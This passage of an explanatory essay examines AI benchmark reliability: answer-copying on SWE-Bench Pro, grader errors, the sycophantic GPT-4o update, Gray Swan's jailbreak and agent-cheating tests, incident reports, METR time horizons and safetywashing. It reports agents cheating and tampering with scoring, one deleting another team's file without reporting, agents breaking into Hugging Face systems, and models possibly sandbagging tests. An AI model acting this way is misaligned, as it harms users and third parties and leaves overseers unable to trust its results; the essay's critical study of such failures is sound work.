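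In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how such restrictions affect scores. Jain works at Cursor, which has its own model, Composer. The stricter harness removed the project history and allowed internet access only for installing software packages. SWE-bench Multilingual, in the table below, has 300 items in nine programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Usual harness | Restricted harness |
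|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The restrictions also changed the rankings. Composer 2.5 was ninth of the 18 model settings that Jain lists for Multilingual but came last in the restricted harness.

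An AI auditor read all 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts on Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones, about 400, had retrieved the fix. The restrictions lowered the number of solved items by only about 100, so Opus could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those 400 without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may even have come from losing ordinary help, such as online documentation.

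A benchmark could reasonably test whether a model can find a published fix for a bug, since a programmer who found one would usually be right to use it. But a score that mixes finding answers with working them out is little help in predicting how a model will handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from the projects they supply.

### Datacurve's audit

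The startup Datacurve published its own criticism of Pro in May 2026, together with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve had picked 30 items at random from each benchmark and run ten model configurations on each item three times. A language model then judged whether each solution worked. By its verdicts, Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

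VentureBeat adds Pro's two error rates, 8.5% and 24%, to conclude that its graders were wrong about a third of the time. This is valid only if both rates are shares of all attempts. If 8.5% is the share of wrong solutions that passed and 24% the share of correct ones that failed, the overall error rate is between the two. With only 30 items, a few bad ones could also have a large effect on the rates, and the judge made mistakes too. The audit is still consistent with OpenAI's later finding that Pro's graders rejected many correct solutions.

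Datacurve also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the fix from the project history in more than 12% of their attempts on Pro, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. For Opus 4.6, these attempts made up about a quarter of its passes. Jain found that restricting access lowered the same model's Pro score by less than a point. The two tests used different setups, and Jain notes that the prompt affects how often agents look for answers. Opus 4.6 may also have copied fixes for bugs it could have fixed anyway.

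DeepSWE avoids several of these problems by design. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks in 91 projects, with hand-written graders that check what the code does rather than how it does it. Agents have no internet access. The reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for Pro, although the instructions are only about half as long as Pro's.

The models' first scores were much further apart. GPT-5.5 scored 70%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, although Haiku had scored 39% on Pro. A wide spread is useful for choosing a model, but it does not show that the graders are right, because harder tasks would also push weak models towards zero.

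Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, checked whether each reference solution passed its own grader, which requires no AI model. Of the 113 solutions, 4 failed. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests unreliable or the software environment out of date. In June, Datacurve announced in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) that it had removed unreliable tests, fixed changes in the environment and moved grading to a separate, clean copy of each project. Most scores moved by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

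### What the auditors stood to gain

OpenAI sells coding models, and its GPT-5.5 scored well below Claude Fable 5's 80.3% on Pro, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding agent index in June, because some models had copied fixes from the project history. The Decoder reports that this change raised OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, moving it ahead of Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

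Datacurve gains if developers leave Pro for its own benchmark. Cursor runs CursorBench, a benchmark built on private code, and Jain's post recommends that approach. Scale AI, which made Pro, sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks. Yu and colleagues are university researchers, except for one who is independent.

These interests are a reason to look closely at the evidence, but not to dismiss it. The largest drop Jain found on Pro was for Cursor's own model. OpenAI had to retract advice it had given only months earlier. The researchers with no product to sell found weak tests in both benchmarks before Datacurve or OpenAI published anything about Pro's tests.

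### DeepSWE after five months

The top scores on DeepSWE are no longer widely spread. In the November 2026 list from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, the top ten entries score between 73.7% and 79.0%. Meta's Muse Wonder Full leads at 79.0%, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 77.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 74.1%. The order within this group means little. With 113 tasks, a score near 79% has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and developers ran many of these tests themselves, not all with the same harness. The lower scores on altered DeepSWE tasks, described earlier, are another reason for caution.

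In October, Artificial Analysis in turn replaced DeepSWE in its index with FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives no reason for the change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes tasks written by the projects' own maintainers and graded on whether a maintainer would accept the code. It reports a rate of wrong passes 81% lower than Pro's, but elsewhere gives the same figure for all grading errors.

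Cognition keeps the tasks private. In Artificial Analysis' current version of the test, agents may use the internet, but an attempt scores zero if a check of its record shows that the agent looked up the published solution.

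## What happens to safety tests as new risks and abilities appear?

Someone who trusts an obsolete coding benchmark may choose the second-best coding model. Developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a wrong decision can harm many people.

Even a well-made safety test that nobody has trained on can become irrelevant as models and their risks change. Existing tests may not cover a harm at all. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. A test may also cover a harm only in an outdated form, such as by checking single chat replies when the model now works as an agent that can delete files. And if a model passes every item on a test of a dangerous ability, the test can no longer show that the model lacks that ability.

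### The flattering GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update four days later.

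OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
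| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company also had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI adds that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made sycophancy more dangerous.

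The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it judged the new model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, such a trial will favour a model that has learned to be agreeable. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes one by one, and each had looked beneficial, but it believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

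OpenAI went ahead with the release because the numbers were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts look prescient now, although some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. One failed release also doesn't show how often such doubts are groundless.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy, the harm it had just discovered, to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good, and it planned an optional early-access phase for some releases. These last two changes have a better chance than the sycophancy tests of catching a harm that nobody has written a test for, because they give weight to people who notice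 something odd.

### From chat replies to agents' conduct

A traditional misuse test sends a model a harmful request and checks whether the model helps. This makes sense for a chatbot, which can only do harm through what it writes. An agent can also do harm while carrying out a reasonable request.

Testers moved towards testing agents in stages. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025), an AI security startup, ran a public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which participants tried to make agents misbehave in 44 ways. They succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, across 22 models. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added more complex cyberattack scenarios and tested whether models can persuade other models, a risk that matters more when agents deal with each other.

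The startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks include both kinds of test. The chemical and biological misuse tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Another test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Lower figures are better throughout the table.

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
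|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order on all three tests, but three models from two companies are far too few to show that one kind of test can replace the other. A model does well on the misuse tests by refusing, whereas the request in the cheating test is legitimate, and a model that refused it would be useless.

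*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A chatbot given the same request could only have suggested which files to delete, and a person might have checked with the other team first. The request itself was harmless, so a safety test built from a list of harmful requests would not include it.

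The cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

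Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it does not show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. A model scores 4% if it always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheats in 4% of its runs in every scenario. In the first case the developer can look for a specific fault, but in the second the model might cheat anywhere. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not for Gemini 3.8 Flash's result, because a rate of 62.8% requires cheating in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

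Most of these tasks are low-stakes, and a model that takes shortcuts with a storage area won't necessarily do something worse elsewhere. However, according to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

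Misuse tests can also be out of date when they report only the success rate per attempt. If one attempt has a 2.9% chance of breaking the safeguards, twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time (1 − 0.971²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats a failed trick will do worse than this, and someone who learns from each refusal, or has an agent try thousands of variations, may do much better. The rate per attempt is fine for comparing models, but it understates the risk from a determined attacker.

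### What users complain about

Incident records can help testers find harms that their benchmarks leave out. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, drawn from sources including GitHub and the forum Hacker News. A language model sorted each report into one or more categories.

| Category | Share of reports |
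|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% |
| Access without permission | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 6.0% |
| Tampering with tests | 1.2% |

A benchmark that tested only whether agents game their scores would miss most of these complaints. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader and would cover some of the destructive actions, such as deleting the file. Overeagerness seems to need its own test, because it is the largest named category and an agent can do far more than the user wanted without trying to fool anyone.

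The figures are a poor guide to how common each problem is. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come from places where programmers gather, so trouble with code is bound to be overrepresented. The reports also don't show how often agents did the same work without trouble. About 79% of them describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Testers who followed the counts would spend most of their time on minor problems, so the 121 severe cases are probably a better place to look for missing tests.

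### Ruling out a dangerous ability

In dangerous-capability tests, unlike tests of conduct, a low score is reassuring. Developers often test a skill that a model would need to cause serious harm but that isn't enough on its own. If the model lacks that skill, it probably can't cause the harm, but having the skill doesn't show that it can.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. The odds that a model has the dangerous ability, after a test result, are

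new odds = old odds × P(result | has the ability) / P(result | lacks the ability)

Suppose testers initially think there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that a model has the ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 98% of the time. The pass rate of models without the ability depends on how good those models have become.

| Share of models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
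|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 71% |
| 95% | 9% | 20.5% |

As long as few harmless models pass the test, a fail nearly rules out the ability and a pass is a serious warning. Once almost every new model passes, a pass leaves the testers' estimate at about 20%, where it started. The test items haven't changed, but they no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

How reassuring a fail is also depends on the 98% pass rate among models that have the ability. Such a model may fail because its harness is poor, it runs out of time, it refuses, or it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. If these models failed 20% of the time instead of 2%, a model that failed in the top row would have a 5% chance of having the ability, about ten times as high as before. A developer who wants to use a fail as evidence of safety therefore has to show that they tried hard to get the model to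 pass.

### Tests that stopped ruling anything out

AI research is one of the abilities developers watch most closely, because a model that could do it alone might speed up the development of stronger models. Anthropic used automated tests to show that earlier models fell short of its threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests in early 2026, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no.

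That survey was probably better evidence than the saturated tests, since the researchers knew the job and had seen the model at work. But the researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders can't check their opinions. A survey is also an imprecise way to detect a model that is almost good enough.

Tests of hacking ability had the same problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the cyber benchmark Cybench as saturated when it released Opus 4.6. In a separate study of 22 models, Kouremetis found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests and warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task.

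When a model cheats to pass a dangerous-capability test, the result errs on the side of caution, because the model looks more dangerous than it is. Cheating may also make some benchmarks look saturated before they are. If testers threw out the passes in which a model found the answer online, the remaining scores might still show differences between models. To do this, someone has to read the records of the runs, as CAIS and Cursor did for SWE-Bench Pro.

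A developer that can no longer rule out a dangerous ability can instead argue that safeguards will stop people from using it. In biology, that argument relies on tests like Gray Swan's, which measure how often jailbreaks succeed, rather than tests of what a model knows. It is weaker in one respect, because the safeguards have to withstand every attempt to extract knowledge that a less capable model couldn't supply at all.

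### METR's time horizon

One way to try to avoid a fixed ceiling is to report the length of the tasks a model can do instead of a percentage. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, calls this the time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

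METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In symbols, using the function σ from the model of benchmark scores described earlier,

P(success) = σ( β( log₂ h − log₂ t ) )

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 0.7, the model should succeed on half of four-hour tasks and on about 80% of one-hour tasks.

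The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work by itself, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

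### How the tasks ran out

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The additions narrowed the intervals around strong models' estimated horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The larger task set helped only briefly. METR (2026) already described it as "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February. The Decoder reported that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

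In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) says that none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. The interval's upper end, 55 hours, is almost twice that, so it comes from extending the curve past the data.

The estimates become less precise as models improve, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model passes 70% of the 31 long tasks. The standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 16 points either way. With β at 0.7, success at that level falls by about 15 points each time tasks double in length, so the estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. METR's note gives a similar figure, often a factor of two. If the model passes 90% of the long tasks, the curve is flatter and the uncertainty grows to a factor of about three. If it passes all of them, those tasks set no upper limit on the estimate.

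The human times are uncertain too, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Timing two people on each of the remaining 26 would take at least 416 hours of expert work, and more for every failed attempt.

With so few failures, the choice of curve matters more. METR explains that an occasional failure on a very easy task makes the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would reduce 16 hours to about 10. METR also found a mistake in its fitting method, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

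In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the usual assumption fits fairly well. But difficulty may level off again among tasks longer than any in the set, and a model that reached that range could then advance very quickly.

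### What METR used instead

METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and that the tasks could not be used to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend in earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and its own observations. For example, the model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

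Those observations are real evidence, because they show the model failing at something that research requires. The trend is a weaker basis for a safety decision. It predicts ordinary progress well, but a test is most needed when a model departs from the trend. The trend also depends on which tasks are used. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled every 165 days on METR's old task set and every 131 days on the new one.

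METR has since made its tests harder and less tidy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

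These failures again give some grounds for ruling out dangerous abilities, because a model that can't design a useful test of AI is unlikely to be able to run an AI research programme by itself. But a person has to judge each design, which takes longer than automatic scoring and leaves more room for disagreement.

Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A script can keep getting faster, so this kind of test can distinguish between models for longer than a set of tasks with a pass mark. However, this was a pilot with a single task, and speed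 is unusually easy to measure. Comparing two models also doesn't show how close either is to a dangerous threshold.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, the study suggested that AI might have doubled the speed. Such an estimate is much closer to what people want to know than results from any set of test items. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which important evidence was missing, and it said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take much of this assessment on trust, whereas they can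 dispute a benchmark by looking at its items and scores.

### Why keep the old tests?

A test that every new model passes can still catch a regression, meaning a later version that has got worse. Developers change their models often, and a change meant to improve one thing can make another worse. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a regression, and OpenAI solved the immediate problem by returning to an earlier version with more balanced answers. Even an easy sycophancy test, on which the earlier version would have scored close to 100%, might well have given a warning.

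A decline is easier to detect when it starts from a near-perfect score. If a model gives acceptable answers to 99% of 500 items and its next version to 95%, the four-point drop is 3.7 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A drop from 50% to 46% on the same number of items is only about 1.3 standard errors. For behaviour that a developer wants to preserve, such as refusing to help with a weapon or admitting a mistake, saturation is the goal, and running the test again costs little.

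The argument is much weaker for dangerous abilities. A developer gains little by confirming that its latest model still passes a biology test that the last one passed. If the score fell, the likely causes would include a broken test harness, more refusals, or a model deliberately underperforming, none of which would show that the model had lost the ability. Old dangerous-capability tests remain useful for smaller models, which may still fail them. A developer releasing a model small enough to run on a phone might not need a harder test.

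## Does a high score on one test predict scores on others?

No benchmark contains exactly the tasks a user has in mind, so anyone who relies on a score assumes that it predicts performance on other tasks. Suppose model A scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark and model B scores 70%. On a different mathematics benchmark, A is much more likely to beat B again than to score about 80%.

Recht and colleagues found that every model's accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but the order of the models hardly changed. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that this is typical. In his view, benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models, because rankings, unlike absolute scores, carry over to other datasets.

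A dataset can change scores without changing ranks. If the answer key is wrong on a random 10% of items, for example, good models lose more points than bad ones but stay ahead of them. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a related theoretical result that using only one label per item is best for ranking models when annotators are unreliable.

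### ImageNot

The rebuilt ImageNet test kept the original's categories, image source and labelling method. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed all three. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 categories, none of them in ImageNet. A program picked web images whose captions resembled a category's dictionary definition, and nobody checked the labels. The two collections look so different that a model trained to tell their images apart was right 97% of the time.

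Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on ImageNot. They gave each design the same tuning budget so that they couldn't keep adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the order of the nine designs was the same. On both datasets, the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet, the oldest.

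This is strong evidence that a design that won on ImageNet would also have won on a very different dataset. It is weaker evidence about finished models, because every design had a chance to learn the new categories. The nine designs also span a decade of progress, and large gaps in performance are easier to reproduce than small ones. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images, the top two designs swapped places on both datasets.

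### Models that prepared for different exams

ImageNet researchers mostly trained their models on the same images, but language-model developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret. A language model may therefore rank first on a test because it was trained more on that kind of question. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam.

One remedy is to train every model on a benchmark's own practice data before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for each of 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

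| Benchmarks compared | τ, models as released | τ, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| All 24, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K and MathQA) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before the extra training and 88% after it. Even the two mathematics benchmarks ranked only about 78% of pairs in the same order before the extra training.

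Unequal practice therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test can rank models that far apart in size. Benchmarks would probably agree less about the five best models. The ranking after practice is also the right one only for someone who plans to train the model further, since anyone else needs to know how it performs as released.

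In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared models for benchmarks without using practice data. Each model first trained on one solved example. It then trained on the test questions without their answers, earning a reward when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning beat the base model by about 27 points on average. After all the models, including the base model, trained this way, the gap almost vanished, although the DeepSeek-R1-Distill version kept a lead.

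Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. Their preparation may instead have taught the base model some of the same reasoning skills. In either case, the 27-point lead poorly predicted how the models would compare after a little more training.

When a leaderboard combines many benchmarks into one ranking, adding weak models can also change which model leads. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average place on three tasks, and A leads because it beats B on the first two. Two weak models then join, finishing last on those two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt notes in an essay that this can happen on popular multi-task benchmarks.

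### Extracting a general factor

If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, a single number can summarise much of a table of scores. The scores in the table below are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 20% | −2.0 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10% | −1.6 |
| C | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| D | 60% | 80% | 40% | 1.6 |
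| E | 70% | 70% | 50% | 2.0 |

To get the last column, first put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is 14.1 points for all three. Call the results z. Mathematics has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other two, and science and coding have a correlation of 0.8. Then find the weighted sum that varies most across the models, with weights whose squares add up to 1:

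g = 0.59 z(mathematics) + 0.57 z(science) + 0.57 z(coding)

The weights are almost equal, so g is close to a simple average. Each of the three rescaled benchmarks has a variance of 1, and g has a variance of 2.73, so g accounts for 91% of the total variation. This method is principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark, so its percentages refer only to variation the benchmarks share.

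The other 9% includes specialised ability. Model D's general score predicts about 73% on science, but the model gets 80%. Model E's general score predicts about 76%, but the model gets 70%. For someone who wants help with science, D is the better choice despite its lower general score.

The 91% also depends on which models are in the table. Without A and B, it falls to 79%, because the remaining models have more similar scores and their individual strengths matter more. Buyers usually choose among models with similar scores.

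### How much one number can predict

In real tables the first component is nearly as dominant. It explained 70% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' scores before the extra training and 86% after it. Researchers agree less about what remains. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one earlier analysis that found three factors and another that found eight, and notes that the count depends on the statistical rule as well as the data.

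A dominant factor need not be an ability in the usual sense. Kearns found that the dominant factor in scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, mostly tracked the number of parameters. He proposed a "structured capabilities" model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities produce the scores with some measurement error. Once size is accounted for this way, no dominant factor remains. His model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after adjusting for complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that extracts abilities from scores but doesn't account for measurement error.

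A single number can still be useful for linking tests. The S-shaped model of Ho and colleagues, described earlier, puts all AI models and benchmarks on one scale. It can compare two AI models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models connect the benchmarks they were run on. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%.

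The combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Models may also specialise, since Gemini models did better than the scale predicted on the image benchmark, while Claude models did worse.

A harder check is to predict scores on benchmarks left out of the estimate. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks. They withheld whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the models on the rest, and compared that ranking with the withheld results. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.84, depending on which models they included.

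If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.80 means about four in five pairs of models keep their order. The pairs that switch mostly have similar scores. Using all available benchmarks instead of a standard set of up to ten raised the correlation by only about 0.035.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something else?

Some newer benchmarks, such as GDPval (professional tasks) and the τ-Bench family (tool use by agents over many steps), imitate paid work. Zhu asked whether these measure anything that a general index does not, using scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with a score on every benchmark. A configuration is a model at a particular effort setting, so some models appear more than once.

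If economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability, they should form a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it had more variance than the corresponding factor in 95% of random tables of the same size. The first factor's variance was 9.53 out of 12, far above the threshold. The second factor's was 0.91, below its threshold of about 1.57. Newer models tend to do better on everything, so Zhu also removed the effect of release date, and again only one factor passed. The economic benchmarks did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but those factors were strongly correlated and the estimates were imprecise.

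Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average cut the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. Squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

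The structural test supports one factor and the predictive test supports three, largely because they use different standards. In the structural test, a second factor had to account for more variation than one and a half benchmarks. Extra factors passed the predictive test if they improved predictions by a small but consistent amount. A sample of 96 configurations can be enough to detect such an improvement without being enough to establish a separate factor.

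The predictive result is weaker evidence for a distinct economic ability than it may seem. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The eleven predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three, and Zhu says that withholding all four at once would have been a sharper test. The advantage of using three factors reversed with tree-based methods, although these predicted less well overall. The results are a good reason to publish the twelve scores separately, but they don't show that the four economic benchmarks measure economic usefulness. Showing that would require comparing the scores with results from real work.

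Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. A general index may therefore be more useful for comparing this year's models with last year's than for choosing between two models from the same month.

### Safety scores and general ability

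If most benchmarks track general ability, some safety benchmarks may too. A developer could then train a larger model and present the rise in its "safety" score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used that term for this practice and looked for benchmarks that allow it. They calculated a general score for 26 chat models from ordinary benchmarks, as in the invented table, and compared it with each model's rank on safety benchmarks. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to look safer.

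| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about social groups, where the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Similar questions, where the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
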